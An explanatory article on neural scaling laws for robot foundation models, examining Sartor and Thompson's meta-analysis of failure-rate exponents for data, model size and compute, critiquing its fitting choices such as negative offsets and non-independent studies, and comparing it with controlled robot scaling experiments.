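# Neural scaling laws for robot foundation models: the Sartor and Thompson meta-analysis

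## What a scaling law is and how Sartor and Thompson looked for one in robotics

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its size, training data or compute (the number of calculations used in training) grows. Since 2020, developers of language models have relied on such formulas to judge how large a model to build before they pay for it. If a similar formula holds for robots that learn from data, developers could use it to estimate how much more data or compute the robots need before they are reliable enough for ordinary work.

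In January 2024, Sebastian Sartor began a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). By May, Sartor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had posted a first paper on scaling laws in robotics, which they replaced with a longer version in January 2025. They collected results that other groups had published, fitted a curve to each set, and averaged the steepness of the curves. They concluded that robots' failure rates, meaning the share of attempts in which the robot does not complete the task, fall along power laws, and fall faster than the errors of language models do.

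### Power laws

Suppose that a robot fails in 40% of its attempts after training on 100 demonstrations (recorded examples of the task). If the scaling exponent is −0.3, ten times as many demonstrations multiply the failure rate by 10^(−0.3), or about one half. The robot then fails in 20% of attempts after 1,000 demonstrations, 10% after 10,000 and 5% after 100,000. The failure rate falls more slowly when the exponent is closer to zero. With an exponent of −0.1, reaching 20% would take about 100,000 demonstrations.

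Real curves often flatten before they reach zero, because some failures have causes that more data cannot remove, such as a gripper that slips. A constant allows for this, and the full formula reads:

failure rate = A · x^(exponent) + E

Here x is the amount of the input (demonstrations, model parameters or units of compute). E is the offset, intended to represent the failure rate that remains no matter how much of the input is added. A is the difference between the failure rate and the offset when x equals 1, so its value depends on the unit used for x. If the offset made up 8 of the 40 percentage points in the example, the same exponent would give failure rates of 24%, 16% and 12%, and the rate would never fall below 8%.

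### Why language-model developers came to rely on scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, the word fragments in which such models take in text. They measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct next token. The loss followed power laws with exponents of −0.076 for model size, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute, so doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by only about 5%. (Sartor and Thompson's table of comparison values swaps the exponents for model size and data.) Each law holds only when the other inputs are plentiful enough not to limit the model.

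The gain of 5% per doubling was small but regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer could measure the curve on cheap models and extend it to an expensive one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this mattered commercially because a developer can usually afford to train a very large model only once and has to choose its size beforehand.

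Scaling laws are also used to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, but the first recommendation was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into a larger model, which, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), led to very large models such as GPT-3. They favored size even though data has the steeper exponent, because larger models also learn more from each token. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann's makes both about 3.2 times larger. Hoffmann's team tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion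 tokens with the same compute.

Much of the disagreement arose because Kaplan's group used one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training steps shrink over time) for all its models, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. The two groups had arrived at quite different rules even though they worked on the same kind of model and had full control over their experiments. This is a reason for caution in robotics, where Sartor and Thompson had to work with experiments that dozens of groups had designed for other purposes.

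Hoffmann and colleagues also included a constant, E, in their formula to represent the part of natural text that no model could predict. Sartor and Thompson's formula has the same form but covers only one input at a time.

### Robot foundation models and language-model planners

For most of its history, robot learning meant training one model for one task on one machine. A robot foundation model is a large model trained on varied data and meant to be adapted to many tasks. The best-known kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the apple in the bowl" and outputs robot movements. To build one, developers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the internet, called the backbone, and add a part that produces actions.

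Another way to use a language model in a robot is to have it plan while other software controls the movements. The model receives a request and a description of the scene, and returns a list of steps or a short program that the robot carries out with its existing skills. The model's size may affect whether the plan makes sense, but it doesn't affect how well the robot grips objects.

Sartor and Thompson cover both uses. The first version of their paper reports them separately and includes six studies of language models in robotics, all of which varied model size. The appendix of the revised version lists these studies in the same table as the robot foundation models.

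### Finding the studies

Sartor and Thompson gathered 327 papers from published surveys of the field, lists that researchers keep on the code-sharing site GitHub, newsletters, and the citations in papers they already had. These sources reflect what researchers in the field already notice, so the search may favour well-known systems. It may also favour successful results, since a group whose robot did not improve with more data has less reason to publish that result.

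They then screened for papers that gave success rates as numbers and searched these for scaling studies, meaning sets of results where one input varies and the rest stay fixed. Only 13% of the papers, about forty at most, contained any. Most robotics groups reported how well their system worked at only one size and on one dataset.

Sartor and Thompson kept the studies with at least three data points, the fewest that can determine a formula with three constants. This left 214 studies, of which 147 were on data, 43 on model size and 24 on compute. There are far more studies than papers because one paper can contain many studies. All 24 compute studies come from one 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, who tried four ways of adapting a pretrained model on six groups of simulated tasks.

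### Fitting a curve to each study

Sartor and Thompson fitted a separate curve to each study, with its own A, exponent and offset. One of the source papers is *CLIPort*, in which Shridhar, Manuelli and Fox (2021) trained a simulated robot arm with a suction gripper to follow written instructions, such as to pack boxes of named colours into a larger box. They trained the model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations and scored it over 100 test runs each time. One row in Sartor and Thompson's tables closely matches the results for this task, with A = 48.59, an exponent of −0.38 and an offset of −1.62.

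| Demonstrations | Success score | Failure rate | Failure rate from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| 100 | 92.7% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The curve stays within about 1.5 percentage points of every result, and its R², the share of the variation in the results that it explains, rounds to 1.00. However, its offset is negative, so beyond about 8,000 demonstrations the formula gives a failure rate below 0%, which is impossible. It therefore cannot hold far beyond the measured range.

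The "data" in this example counts only demonstrations. It excludes the millions of captioned images that had already trained CLIP, a network inside the *CLIPort* model. Kaplan's group trained its models from scratch and counted every token. An exponent from a robot study of this type therefore describes what extra demonstrations add to a model that already has a good deal of knowledge. The model in the table also learned only one task, so calling it a "robot foundation model" is a loose use of the term, although Sartor and Thompson count it as one.

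Changing the unit of x changes A but not the exponent, so researchers can average exponents from different studies even when one group counted demonstrations and another counted hours. For one study of model size, for example, A is 9.05 in the first version of the paper and 51,670 in the second, while the exponent (−0.38) and the offset (−0.67) are the same in both, as one would expect if Sartor and Thompson had changed only the unit for counting parameters.

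Using a common unit does not correct for differences in the inputs that each study held fixed. Kaplan's laws hold when nothing else limits the model, and published robot studies don't guarantee that condition. If a group adds demonstrations to a model that is too small, its curve will flatten early, and the fit will show the flattening as an effect of data rather than model size.

### Why they used success rate instead of training loss

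Scaling laws for language describe loss. Robot models also have a loss, usually the gap between the movements they predict and those in the demonstrations. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2025) measures loss in models that imitate recorded behaviour, and reports power laws like those in language, with coefficients that depend heavily on the task, the architecture and the tokenizer, which cuts the input into pieces. This makes losses from unrelated robotics papers very hard to compare.

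Sartor and Thompson preferred to measure outcomes by success rate. Success rates run from 0 to 100% in every paper, and robotics groups commonly publish them. They are also closer to what a user cares about, since a small error in a predicted movement may do no harm or may knock over the glass. Sartor and Thompson also point out in the first version that a success rate can be zero, so researchers can see a capability appear at a scale where smaller models had none.

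Success rate is a coarse measure. With 100 attempts and a true rate of 50%, chance alone typically moves the result by about five percentage points. Studies also define success differently. *CLIPort* gives partial credit, so packing three objects out of five scores 60, whereas other groups count only a finished task. The tasks also differ in difficulty, which Sartor and Thompson list as a limitation. They call for a common benchmark like the one that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, provided for computer vision.

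### Which exponents entered the average

In the revised version, Sartor and Thompson kept only exponents between −1 and 0, which covered 87% of the studies, or about 186 of the 214. An exponent of −1 means that doubling the input halves the failure rate above the offset, and they excluded anything steeper. They also excluded positive exponents, which mean that the robot did worse as the input grew, in the ordinary case where A is above zero. Some of the excluded results may be noise from studies with three or four data points. But they selected results by the exponent, which is the quantity they want to estimate, so their averages are not evidence that more data or larger models help in general.

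The confidence intervals for the averages in the first version match the textbook formula for independent observations of equal weight. A study with three data points therefore counts as much as one with many, and two studies from the same paper count as if unconnected groups had run them. Many meta-analyses, in medicine for example, instead give more weight to more precise studies.

### The two versions of the paper

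The May 2024 version surveyed 198 papers and used the term "embodied AI", meaning AI that acts through a body. The January 2025 revision covers 327 papers and has a new title. For robot foundation models, the first version included 98 studies on data, 24 on model size and 24 on compute. The revision added studies on data and model size, but none on compute. The two versions also filter results differently. The first reported averages for all the fits in its tables and separate averages for those with an R² above 0.7. It also separated seen tasks, which were in the training data, from unseen tasks, which were not.

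The two versions use the same symbols differently. In the first, β is the exponent for every input, α is the multiplier and γ is the offset. In the second, α, β and γ are the exponents for data, model size and compute, and E is the offset. The first version states the formula in the form given above, and the data tables follow that form, as the *CLIPort* row confirms. The revised version prints a different formula, whose signs do not match its own tables.

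## The estimated exponents and how well the fits support them

Sartor and Thompson found in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI* (2024), and again in their 2025 revision, that robots' failure rates fall faster with more data or larger models than with more compute. The average exponents in the revision come from 189 fits.

| Input | Number of fits | Mean exponent | 95% interval for the mean | Median exponent |
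|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | −0.276 | −0.32 to −0.24 | −0.217 |
| Model size | 34 | −0.246 | −0.33 to −0.16 | −0.172 |
| Compute | 24 | −0.141 | −0.19 to −0.09 | −0.105 |

The intervals for data and model size can be calculated from the exponents in the paper's appendix with the standard formula for independent results. The means are further from zero than the medians because each group contains a few very steep fits. Individual exponents for data range from −0.01 to −1.00, so an average is a poor predictor of the exponent for any particular robot.

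### What "doubling performance" means

Sartor and Thompson state that "doubling performance" takes 24 times the data, 56 times the parameters or 736 times the compute. The phrase means halving the part of the failure rate that lies above the offset, since a success rate of, say, 60% cannot double. With an exponent of −0.217, that takes 2^(1/0.217), or about 24, times the data.

The benefit to the robot's user depends on the offset. Suppose a robot fails in 40% of its attempts, and the gap between its failure rate and the offset is halved. If the offset is zero, the failure rate falls to 20%. If the offset is 30%, the gap is 10 points, and the failure rate falls to 35%. If the offset is −20%, the gap is 60 points, and the failure rate falls to 10%.

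The multiples are also very sensitive to the exponent. The figures of 24, 56 and 736 use the median exponents, while the means would give about 12, 17 and 136. For compute, the ends of the exponent's 95% interval correspond to multiples of 38 and 2,200, a range too wide for planning a budget.

### Seen and unseen tasks

The mean exponent for data is −0.389 for tasks in the training data and −0.155 for unseen tasks. With these exponents, halving the part of the failure rate above the offset would take about 6 times as much data for seen tasks and almost 90 times as much for unseen ones. Sartor and Thompson conclude that general-purpose robots need large and diverse datasets.

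However, all 15 fits for seen tasks and 26 of the 27 for unseen tasks come from one system, *CLIPort*. In those experiments, an "unseen" task is a familiar one, such as packing boxes or stacking blocks, in which some of the colours, shapes or objects are new to the robot. When the robot packed pairs of boxes and some of the colours were new, its score rose from 45.6 after one demonstration to only 71.5 after 1,000, against 98.2 with familiar colours. This supports a narrower claim, that more demonstrations with boxes in some colours, such as yellow and brown, are of limited help with boxes in new colours, such as pink.

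Another result from *CLIPort* suggests that the exponent for unseen cases depends on what the demonstrations contain as well as how many there are. A model trained on ten tasks scored 45.8 at putting blocks of new colours into bowls. When its training for the other tasks included those colours, it scored 75.7 with the same number of demonstrations of the bowl task.

Physical and simulated robots are even harder to compare. Two data fits from RT-1, a model that Brohan and colleagues tested on real robots in 2022, have exponents of −0.64 and −0.15. The simulated *CLIPort* fits run from −0.01 to −0.84. The ranges overlap, and the two groups differ in their tasks, models and scoring, so a difference between their average exponents would not show the effect of using real robots.

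### Abilities that appeared only at scale

Sartor and Thompson found that success rates started at zero and then rose in 18 of 275 studies on data and 10 of 125 on model size. These totals are larger than the numbers of fits because they include studies with fewer than three data points. The first version of the paper reports no pattern to which abilities appeared.

A measured success rate of zero does not prove that a robot lacks the ability. A robot that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. A robot can also score zero on a long task because it fails a single step. In *Mobile ALOHA* (2024), Fu, Zhao and Finn trained a two-armed robot on wheels to rinse a pan. With 50 demonstrations, it could do most of the task and grasped the pan every time, but it never turned on the tap, so it scored 0% for the whole task. After they added 825 demonstrations of other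 tasks from a stationary robot, it turned on the tap in 80% of attempts and scored 80% overall.

### The comparison with language and images

Sartor and Thompson find that robotics scales faster than language and about as fast as image generation. For language, they use the exponents of Kaplan and colleagues but swap the values for data and model size. With the correct values, the mean exponent for robots is 2.9 times the language exponent for data and 3.2 times for model size, so robotics still scales faster than language.

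The offset matters more, because Kaplan's formulas have none, while each robot fit has one that can take almost any value. For example, if failure rates fall from 60% to 40%, 30% and 25% with successive tenfold increases in data, and the offset is 20%, the failure rate above the offset halves each time and the exponent is −0.30. Without an offset, the exponent calculated from the first and last of the same results is only −0.13.

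Hoffmann and colleagues included an offset in their formula for language and obtained exponents of −0.34 for model size and −0.28 for data. The robot averages of −0.246 and −0.276 are no steeper. The claim that robots scale faster than language therefore depends on which language formula is used for comparison.

The image fits, which Sartor and Thompson take from Henighan and colleagues (2020), do have offsets, so that comparison is fairer. The image exponents for model size range from −0.13 for 32-by-32-pixel images to −0.24 for 8-by-8-pixel images, and the robot average is close to the upper end. But the comparison includes no image exponents for data, the input with by far the most robot studies.

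Even if the formulas matched, the comparison would be between a failure rate and a loss, and an exponent for one cannot stand in for an exponent for the other. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *TAIL*, the source of all the compute fits, that in robot control the loss on test tasks is often not proportional to performance. In their experiments, retraining the whole model gave the lowest loss on the training data, but the robot succeeded less often than with methods that trained about 1% as many parameters.

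### What the offsets do to the exponents

The appendix lists the constants of every fit in tables. The checks below are recalculations from those tables and the source papers, and do not appear in the meta-analysis.

A high R² is weak evidence here because a curve with three constants can pass through or very near most sets of three points, whatever process produced them. The first version reports a median R² of 0.94 for the data fits, compared with 0.49 for straight lines. But a straight line has only two constants, and it fits poorly when each tenfold increase in data brings a similar gain.

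Comparing the power law with a straight line in the logarithm of the number of demonstrations is a harder test. In *CLIPort*, the failure rates for stacking blocks of new colours into a pyramid were 86.3%, 75.7%, 68.8% and 58.7% after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations. A line that falls 9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in demonstrations comes within 1.2 points of every result. It has the same R² as the published power law, 0.99, with one constant fewer, so these data give no reason to prefer a power law.

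The failure rate on the pyramid task fell by almost a third, even though the published exponent of −0.03 seems to mean that demonstrations hardly help. The exponent is so small because the fitted offset is −52.83. A power law with a large negative offset and a small exponent is almost the same curve as the simple rule.

Negative offsets occur in 92 of the 131 fits for data, 21 of the 34 for model size and 23 of the 24 for compute. Some are harmless, such as −0.09, but others are below −50, so the formula eventually predicts failure rates far below zero.

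The fit for *Mobile ALOHA* shows the problem at a scale that a laboratory could easily reach:

failure rate = 455 · D^(−0.40) − 45

Here D is the number of demonstrations. The fit uses results at 25, 35 and 50 demonstrations, with 20 attempts at each. If the true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over 20 attempts typically differs from it by 11 percentage points through chance alone. The formula gives a failure rate of zero at about 325 demonstrations and a negative rate beyond that.

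The offset of −45 probably reflects the fitting procedure rather than the robot's performance. The lowest failure rate in the study was 50%, and 45 is exactly nine tenths of that. At least 17 of the 26 offsets for unseen tasks in *CLIPort* are also nine tenths of the lowest failure rate, some positive and some negative. Most likely, the fitting program had a preset limit for the offset and stopped when it reached it. If so, the limit also affected the exponents.

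The effect can be large. The curve 720 · D^(−0.68), with no offset, stays within one percentage point of the published *Mobile ALOHA* curve between 25 and 50 demonstrations, so the three results can't be used to distinguish an exponent of −0.40 from one of −0.68. But at 325 demonstrations it gives a failure rate of 14%, while the published curve gives zero.

The exponent generally moves closer to zero when the offset is negative and further from it when the offset is positive. Since most of the offsets are negative, the average exponents may well understate how fast failure rates fell within the measured ranges. This flaw makes the exponents unreliable for extrapolation, though it does not favour the paper's optimistic conclusions.

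Removing the poor fits would not solve this. In the first version, keeping only fits with an R² above 0.7 moved the mean exponent for model size from −0.270 to −0.386. When performance hardly changes, noise makes up most of the variation and R² is low. Filtering by R² therefore tends to remove the flattest curves and make the average steeper.

### The compute exponent

The compute figure has the weakest support. Liu and colleagues were studying how to teach new tasks to a pretrained robot model without retraining all of it, not compute budgets. They tested the model every 5 epochs (passes through the training data) during 100-epoch runs. Sartor and Thompson estimated the compute from the hardware and the training time.

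Each fit therefore follows one model as it trains repeatedly on the same 40 demonstrations per task. Kaplan's compute law instead describes the lowest loss attainable with each compute budget when developers can choose the model's size. A group with ten times the compute would probably use a larger model or more data rather than only repeat the same demonstrations, and the exponent of −0.141 does not describe the effect of either change.

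Another difficulty is that Liu and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily over the run, so a model tested after 20 epochs was still in the middle of its training. A run planned to last only 20 epochs might have done better. A similar problem misled Kaplan's group about model size.

The exponents in the 24 fits also vary by method. The mean is −0.23 for LoRA, which trains small matrices alongside the original model's frozen weights, and about −0.09 for RoboAdapter, which inserts small trainable layers at selected points. LoRA's mean exponent is therefore about 2.5 times as large in magnitude, even though the two methods have a similar number of trainable parameters.

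The revision also compares pretraining with later adaptation, but its four "pretraining" fits are also its four "Kitchen" fits. Their mean exponent is −0.30, compared with −0.11 for the other twenty fits. The Kitchen group had 40 tasks while the others had 8 each, and Liu and colleagues trained more of the model at the Kitchen stage. The steeper exponent could come from the stage of training, the tasks themselves, the number of tasks, or the larger share of the model that was trained.

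### How much averaging helps

Sartor and Thompson chose a meta-analysis because robotics has no standard benchmark. They argue that pooling many tasks, robots and environments makes the findings more general and reduces the biases of individual studies. They acknowledge that most studies have too few data points for precise exponents, that the studies did not follow Hoffmann's rule of increasing data, model size and compute together, and that the analysis ignores differences in architecture.

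Pooling is a reasonable way to reduce random error, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. But it doesn't remove errors that many of the fits share, such as errors from a common limit on the offset, and it helps less when the fits are not independent.

Many of the fits are not independent of each other. *CLIPort* supplies 43 of the 131 data fits. A 2023 paper by Jiang and colleagues on VIMA, a model that follows instructions made of text and images, supplies 18 of the 34 fits for model size. The *CLIPort* fits include several versions of one model on the same tasks, and any peculiarity of the simulator affects them all. One row in the data table, from another paper, appears twice with identical constants.

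Another concern is that Sartor and Thompson excluded exponents that were positive or below −1, which removed 9 studies on model size and 16 on data. They reason that results that worsen with scale do not help predict future improvement, and that gains steeper than −1 are unlikely to last. The two exclusions shift the average in opposite directions, and the appendix does not list the excluded fits, so the net effect is unknown.

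The average includes some disappointing results. One *CLIPort* model scored 23.3 on the pyramid task with new colours after one demonstration per task and 22.2 after 1,000. Its fit has an exponent of −0.01 and an R² of 0.01, but it counts as an improvement in the average.

Averaging the exponents within each paper first, and then across papers, is a simple way to allow for the dependence. For the 131 data fits, which come from 20 papers, this gives a mean of −0.36 with a 95% interval of −0.46 to −0.27. The interval is more than twice as wide as the one in the table, and the mean is steeper than the ordinary mean because the two papers with the most fits have fairly shallow exponents. At this steeper mean, halving the part of the failure rate above the offset would take about 7 times the data, compared with 12 times for the ordinary mean and 24 times for the median.

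## Controlled scaling experiments on data, diversity and model size

In a controlled scaling experiment, one team trains the same kind of model several times, varying one input and holding the rest fixed, and tests every version on the same tasks. This avoids the differences in robots, tasks and scoring that complicate comparisons within the meta-analysis. Since late 2024, several groups have run such experiments on physical robots, some with thousands of hours of data. Few of these groups publish a fitted exponent. Exponents below that are recalculated from published scores use a formula with no offset.

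### Variety of objects and places

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, taught a robot arm one task at a time. In one task, the arm picks up a bottle, tilts it over a mug and sets it down on a coaster. In another, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera, so they could work in many places without moving a robot.

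The team trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 different objects, then on the same numbers of environments, and then on the same numbers of pairs, each combining a new environment with a new object. They tested the models only on objects or environments not in the training data. Testers scored each step of the task from 0 to 3 without knowing which model was running. The study took more than 15,000 trials on a real robot.

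The gap between the score and the maximum fell roughly as a power law. Lin and colleagues left out the offset because six points per curve seemed too few to justify a third constant, a stricter standard than the meta-analysis applied. The raw scores give these exponents:

| Task | Objects | Environments | Environment-object pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | −0.70 | −0.84 | −0.58 |
| Placing the mouse | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.68 |

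With an exponent of −0.68, halving the gap takes about 2.8 times as many pairs. Lin and colleagues used their fit to predict that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99. That is 37 times the largest number they tested, and they left the prediction for others to check.

More demonstrations in the same settings helped much less. With 16 environments and four objects in each, the team varied the number of demonstrations from 64 to 6,400, and the scores levelled off at about 800. The pouring score was 0.76 with 200 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400. A power law fits these results poorly, but fitting one anyway gives an exponent of about −0.12 for both tasks. In the same study, with the same robot and method, the exponent for "data" is about five times as large when x is the number of environment-object pairs as when it is the number of demonstrations.

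Each added pair also brought over 100 more demonstrations, so the main curves mix variety with quantity. The raw scores include runs with a roughly constant total of about 900 demonstrations. In these, the pouring score was 0.63 with 8 pairs, 0.77 with 16 and 0.84 with 32, and the mouse score rose from 0.56 to 0.84 and 0.87. But spreading demonstrations too thinly can lower the score. With about 230 in total, pouring scored 0.69 with 8 pairs and 0.58 with 32, where each pair had only about seven demonstrations.

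Lin and colleagues recommend 32 environment-object pairs with 50 demonstrations each for tasks of this difficulty. Four people collected that much data for two new tasks in one afternoon. In places where it had not been trained, the robot then folded towels in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged chargers in 90%. Each model was trained on a single task, so the study does not estimate how many tasks a general-purpose robot would need to be trained on.

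### More hours of pretraining

Developers of robot foundation models usually measure data in hours. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained their model LingBot-VLA on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings from two-armed robots that people controlled remotely. They tested it on 25 tasks with three kinds of robot. Success rates rose as the hours increased, with no sign of levelling off at 20,000, and the trend was similar on each robot. Wu, Lu and colleagues describe this as a scaling law but give no exponent.

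After training on 130 further demonstrations of each task, the best version of LingBot-VLA succeeded in only 16.9% of attempts across the full set of 100 tasks. A curve that is still rising at this level is weak evidence of how success rates will change near the reliability that a factory or household needs.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) gives enough numbers for an estimate. Xiaomi's robotics team pretrained versions of a 5-billion-parameter model on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers, then gave each version the same further training on robot data. It tested them on storing shoes, packing a bag, organizing a table and tidying a sofa. These tasks were in the training data, but the rooms and objects were new.

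The robot succeeded in 26% of attempts without pretraining on movements, 53% with 2,500 hours of it, 69% with 10,000 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours. Across the three pretrained models, the failure rate therefore fell from 47% to 31% and then 25%. This gives a scaling exponent of about −0.30 between 2,500 and 10,000 hours and about −0.31 between 10,000 and 20,000. The similarity of the two exponents is encouraging, though the three points cover only an eightfold range of data.

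Xiaomi's finished model used over 100,000 hours of data. The scaling tests stopped at 20,000 hours because of the compute budget, so they do not measure what the remaining hours contributed.

The largest dataset with a fitted scaling law belongs to a company, Generalist AI. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a 270,000-hour corpus and a formula relating the amount of pretraining data to the model's error in predicting the next action. The company uses such formulas to estimate how much more data a customer's task will need. Its later model, GEN-1, was trained on half a million hours and still "does not solve all tasks", according to Generalist AI's *GEN-1*.

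### Where more data stopped helping

Adding more data of the same kind can soon stop improving performance. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, trained a two-armed robot to fold clothes using 10 to 160 hours of demonstrations. It succeeded in 34% of attempts after 30 hours, 84% after 120 hours and 82% after 160 hours. The small drop could easily be chance. Between 30 and 120 hours, the failure rate fell with an exponent of about −1.0, far steeper than in Xiaomi's tests. Extrapolating that trend would have predicted a failure rate of about 12% at 160 hours, but the observed rate was 18%.

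Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to situations that are mostly missing from expert demonstrations. Skilled operators rarely drop a sleeve or crumple a shirt halfway through, so the robot never learns how to recover. The team therefore let the robot work alone, had a person take over when it went wrong, and added the person's corrections to the training data. Over three rounds, success rose from 58% to 74%, 82% and 93%. The rounds started from a different model, which the team had trained on ten subtasks, and no comparison group received the same number of additional ordinary demonstrations. The experiment shows that corrections can help substantially, but it does not measure how much better they are than more demonstrations.

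Adding data from other robots can lower success rates. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on a public collection of robot recordings, then added other sources one by one. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, success was 45.1% without pretraining and 54.7% with the public collection. It fell to 48.8% when they added recordings from other real robots, and recovered only to 50.0% with simulated data and recordings in a different control format. In tests on a physical arm, where the operators did not know which model they were testing, adding simulated data made the robot worse at several tasks.

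Wang and colleagues blame interference between robots that differ in build and control. The training budget may also have contributed. A full run of 240,000 steps with 256 samples each uses about 61 million samples, a third of the 180 million in the largest mixture. If every mixture had the same budget, each new source reduced the model's training on the data that had helped it most.

Training on more kinds of robot body did help in a study of walking. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai and colleagues generated about 1,000 bodies by computer, including humanoids and four-legged and six-legged robots. They trained an expert controller for each body, then trained a single model to imitate all the controllers. The more bodies the model trained on, the better it controlled new ones. These bodies all performed the same task and came from one generator, whereas the recordings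 that Wang and colleagues combined also differed in tasks, cameras and control methods.

### Model size

No single rule for balancing model size against data is likely to suit every robot model, because the coefficients in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* vary so much with the tokenizer, the task and the architecture. For example, a group that splits each camera image into more tokens may need a different balance from one that uses fewer.

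Which part of the model grows also matters. For the pouring task, Lin and colleagues tried three sizes of the network that processes images, which scored 0.66, 0.81 and 0.90. Three sizes of the network that generates movements scored 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83. The image network had been pretrained on a large collection of pictures. When the team trained it from scratch instead, it scored 0.03, so size was of no use without pretraining.

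Xiaomi's team compared whole models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters, all pretrained on 20,000 hours of data. The models succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of attempts, which gives an exponent of about −0.44 for the failure rate over the full range. Most of the gain came from the first doubling in size. The numbers of attempts were probably small, since the success rates for storing shoes (58%, 75% and 92%) match 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12.

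Small models may also gain less from additional data. *Training power laws translate to robotics* reports that models below 7 billion parameters stopped absorbing new data in Generalist AI's experiments. Xiaomi's 5-billion-parameter model was still improving at 20,000 hours, so any such threshold probably depends on the amount of data.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of sizes in *ScaleVLA*, comparing backbones with 2 to 552 billion parameters. They froze each backbone, so robot training did not change its weights, and trained the same action-producing part on top of it. Their simulated tests included LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, and LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects or surroundings without retraining the model. The table shows average success rates in percent.

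| Backbone | Parameters | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 91.2 | 29.3 | 45.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 2 billion | 90.7 | 23.3 | 42.8 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 8 billion | 93.7 | 31.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 93.6 | 22.8 | 43.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 32 billion | 94.0 | 30.1 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 96.1 | 45.1 | 54.9 |

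The largest backbone did best on every benchmark, but performance among the smaller ones did not improve steadily with size. On LIBERO, success rose with size in both smaller families. On LIBERO-PRO, however, the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one, and on RoboCasa the models from 2 to 32 billion parameters were within three points of each other. Yu and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of this unevenness could come from chance in training.

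The jump at 552 billion parameters may not be due to size alone. The DeepSeek model comes from another family and had different pretraining. It uses a fraction of its parameters for each token, and it passed more tokens per observation to the rest of the system (568, compared with 212 for the others in the RoboCasa timing tests). Isolating the effect of size would require several models from one family, with the same pretraining and between 32 and 552 billion parameters.

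Yu and colleagues also tested whether a stronger backbone can replace demonstrations. On LIBERO's Goal tasks, the largest backbone reached 87.8% with ten demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter backbone reached 85.6% with fifty. With five demonstrations, the gap between them was 38 points. But both models trained for 5,000 steps in this comparison, and the smaller one learns more slowly. After 20,000 steps on the same five demonstrations, the gap was only about 10 points, so part of the larger backbone's apparent data efficiency came from faster learning. On LIBERO's Long tasks, which chain several steps together, the gap was still 21 points.

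### Comparison with the meta-analysis

Xiaomi's single large experiment on physical robots gave a data exponent of −0.30, close to the mean of −0.276 that Sartor and Thompson inferred from many small studies. The agreement is somewhat loose, given the negative offsets in the meta-analysis.

Scaling exponents for unfamiliar conditions differ between the studies. Sartor and Thompson's mean of −0.155 for unseen tasks comes almost entirely from *CLIPort*, where more demonstrations did not add new colours. Lin and colleagues tested only on unfamiliar objects and places and found exponents of −0.47 to −0.84 when they added variety. When they added only demonstrations, the exponent was about −0.12, close to the value from *CLIPort*. The two sets of results are compatible if the shallow exponent reflects repetitive data rather than a general difficulty with new situations. Lin and colleagues' results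 support Sartor and Thompson's advice to collect diverse data, but the exponent for unseen tasks probably understates the improvement a developer would get by following it.

For model size, the controlled results range from a scaling exponent of −0.44 in Xiaomi's tests to no improvement between 2 and 32 billion parameters on RoboCasa. The average exponent of −0.246 is a poor estimate of either result.

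The controlled experiments also produced results that Sartor and Thompson's filter would remove, because it keeps only exponents between −1 and 0. The clothes-folding exponent between 30 and 120 hours is slightly steeper than −1, and the larger Qwen backbone and the mixed robot data made performance worse. The filtered average therefore describes only cases where scaling worked at an ordinary pace, and a developer cannot know beforehand whether a project will be one of them.

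### Prediction error and real success

Real trials are slow, so many teams track the model's prediction error on demonstrations kept out of training. This error often falls as success rises. When Lin and colleagues added environment-object pairs to the pouring task, the correlation between error and score was −0.98. In Xiaomi's tests, more pretraining data lowered the error and raised real success.

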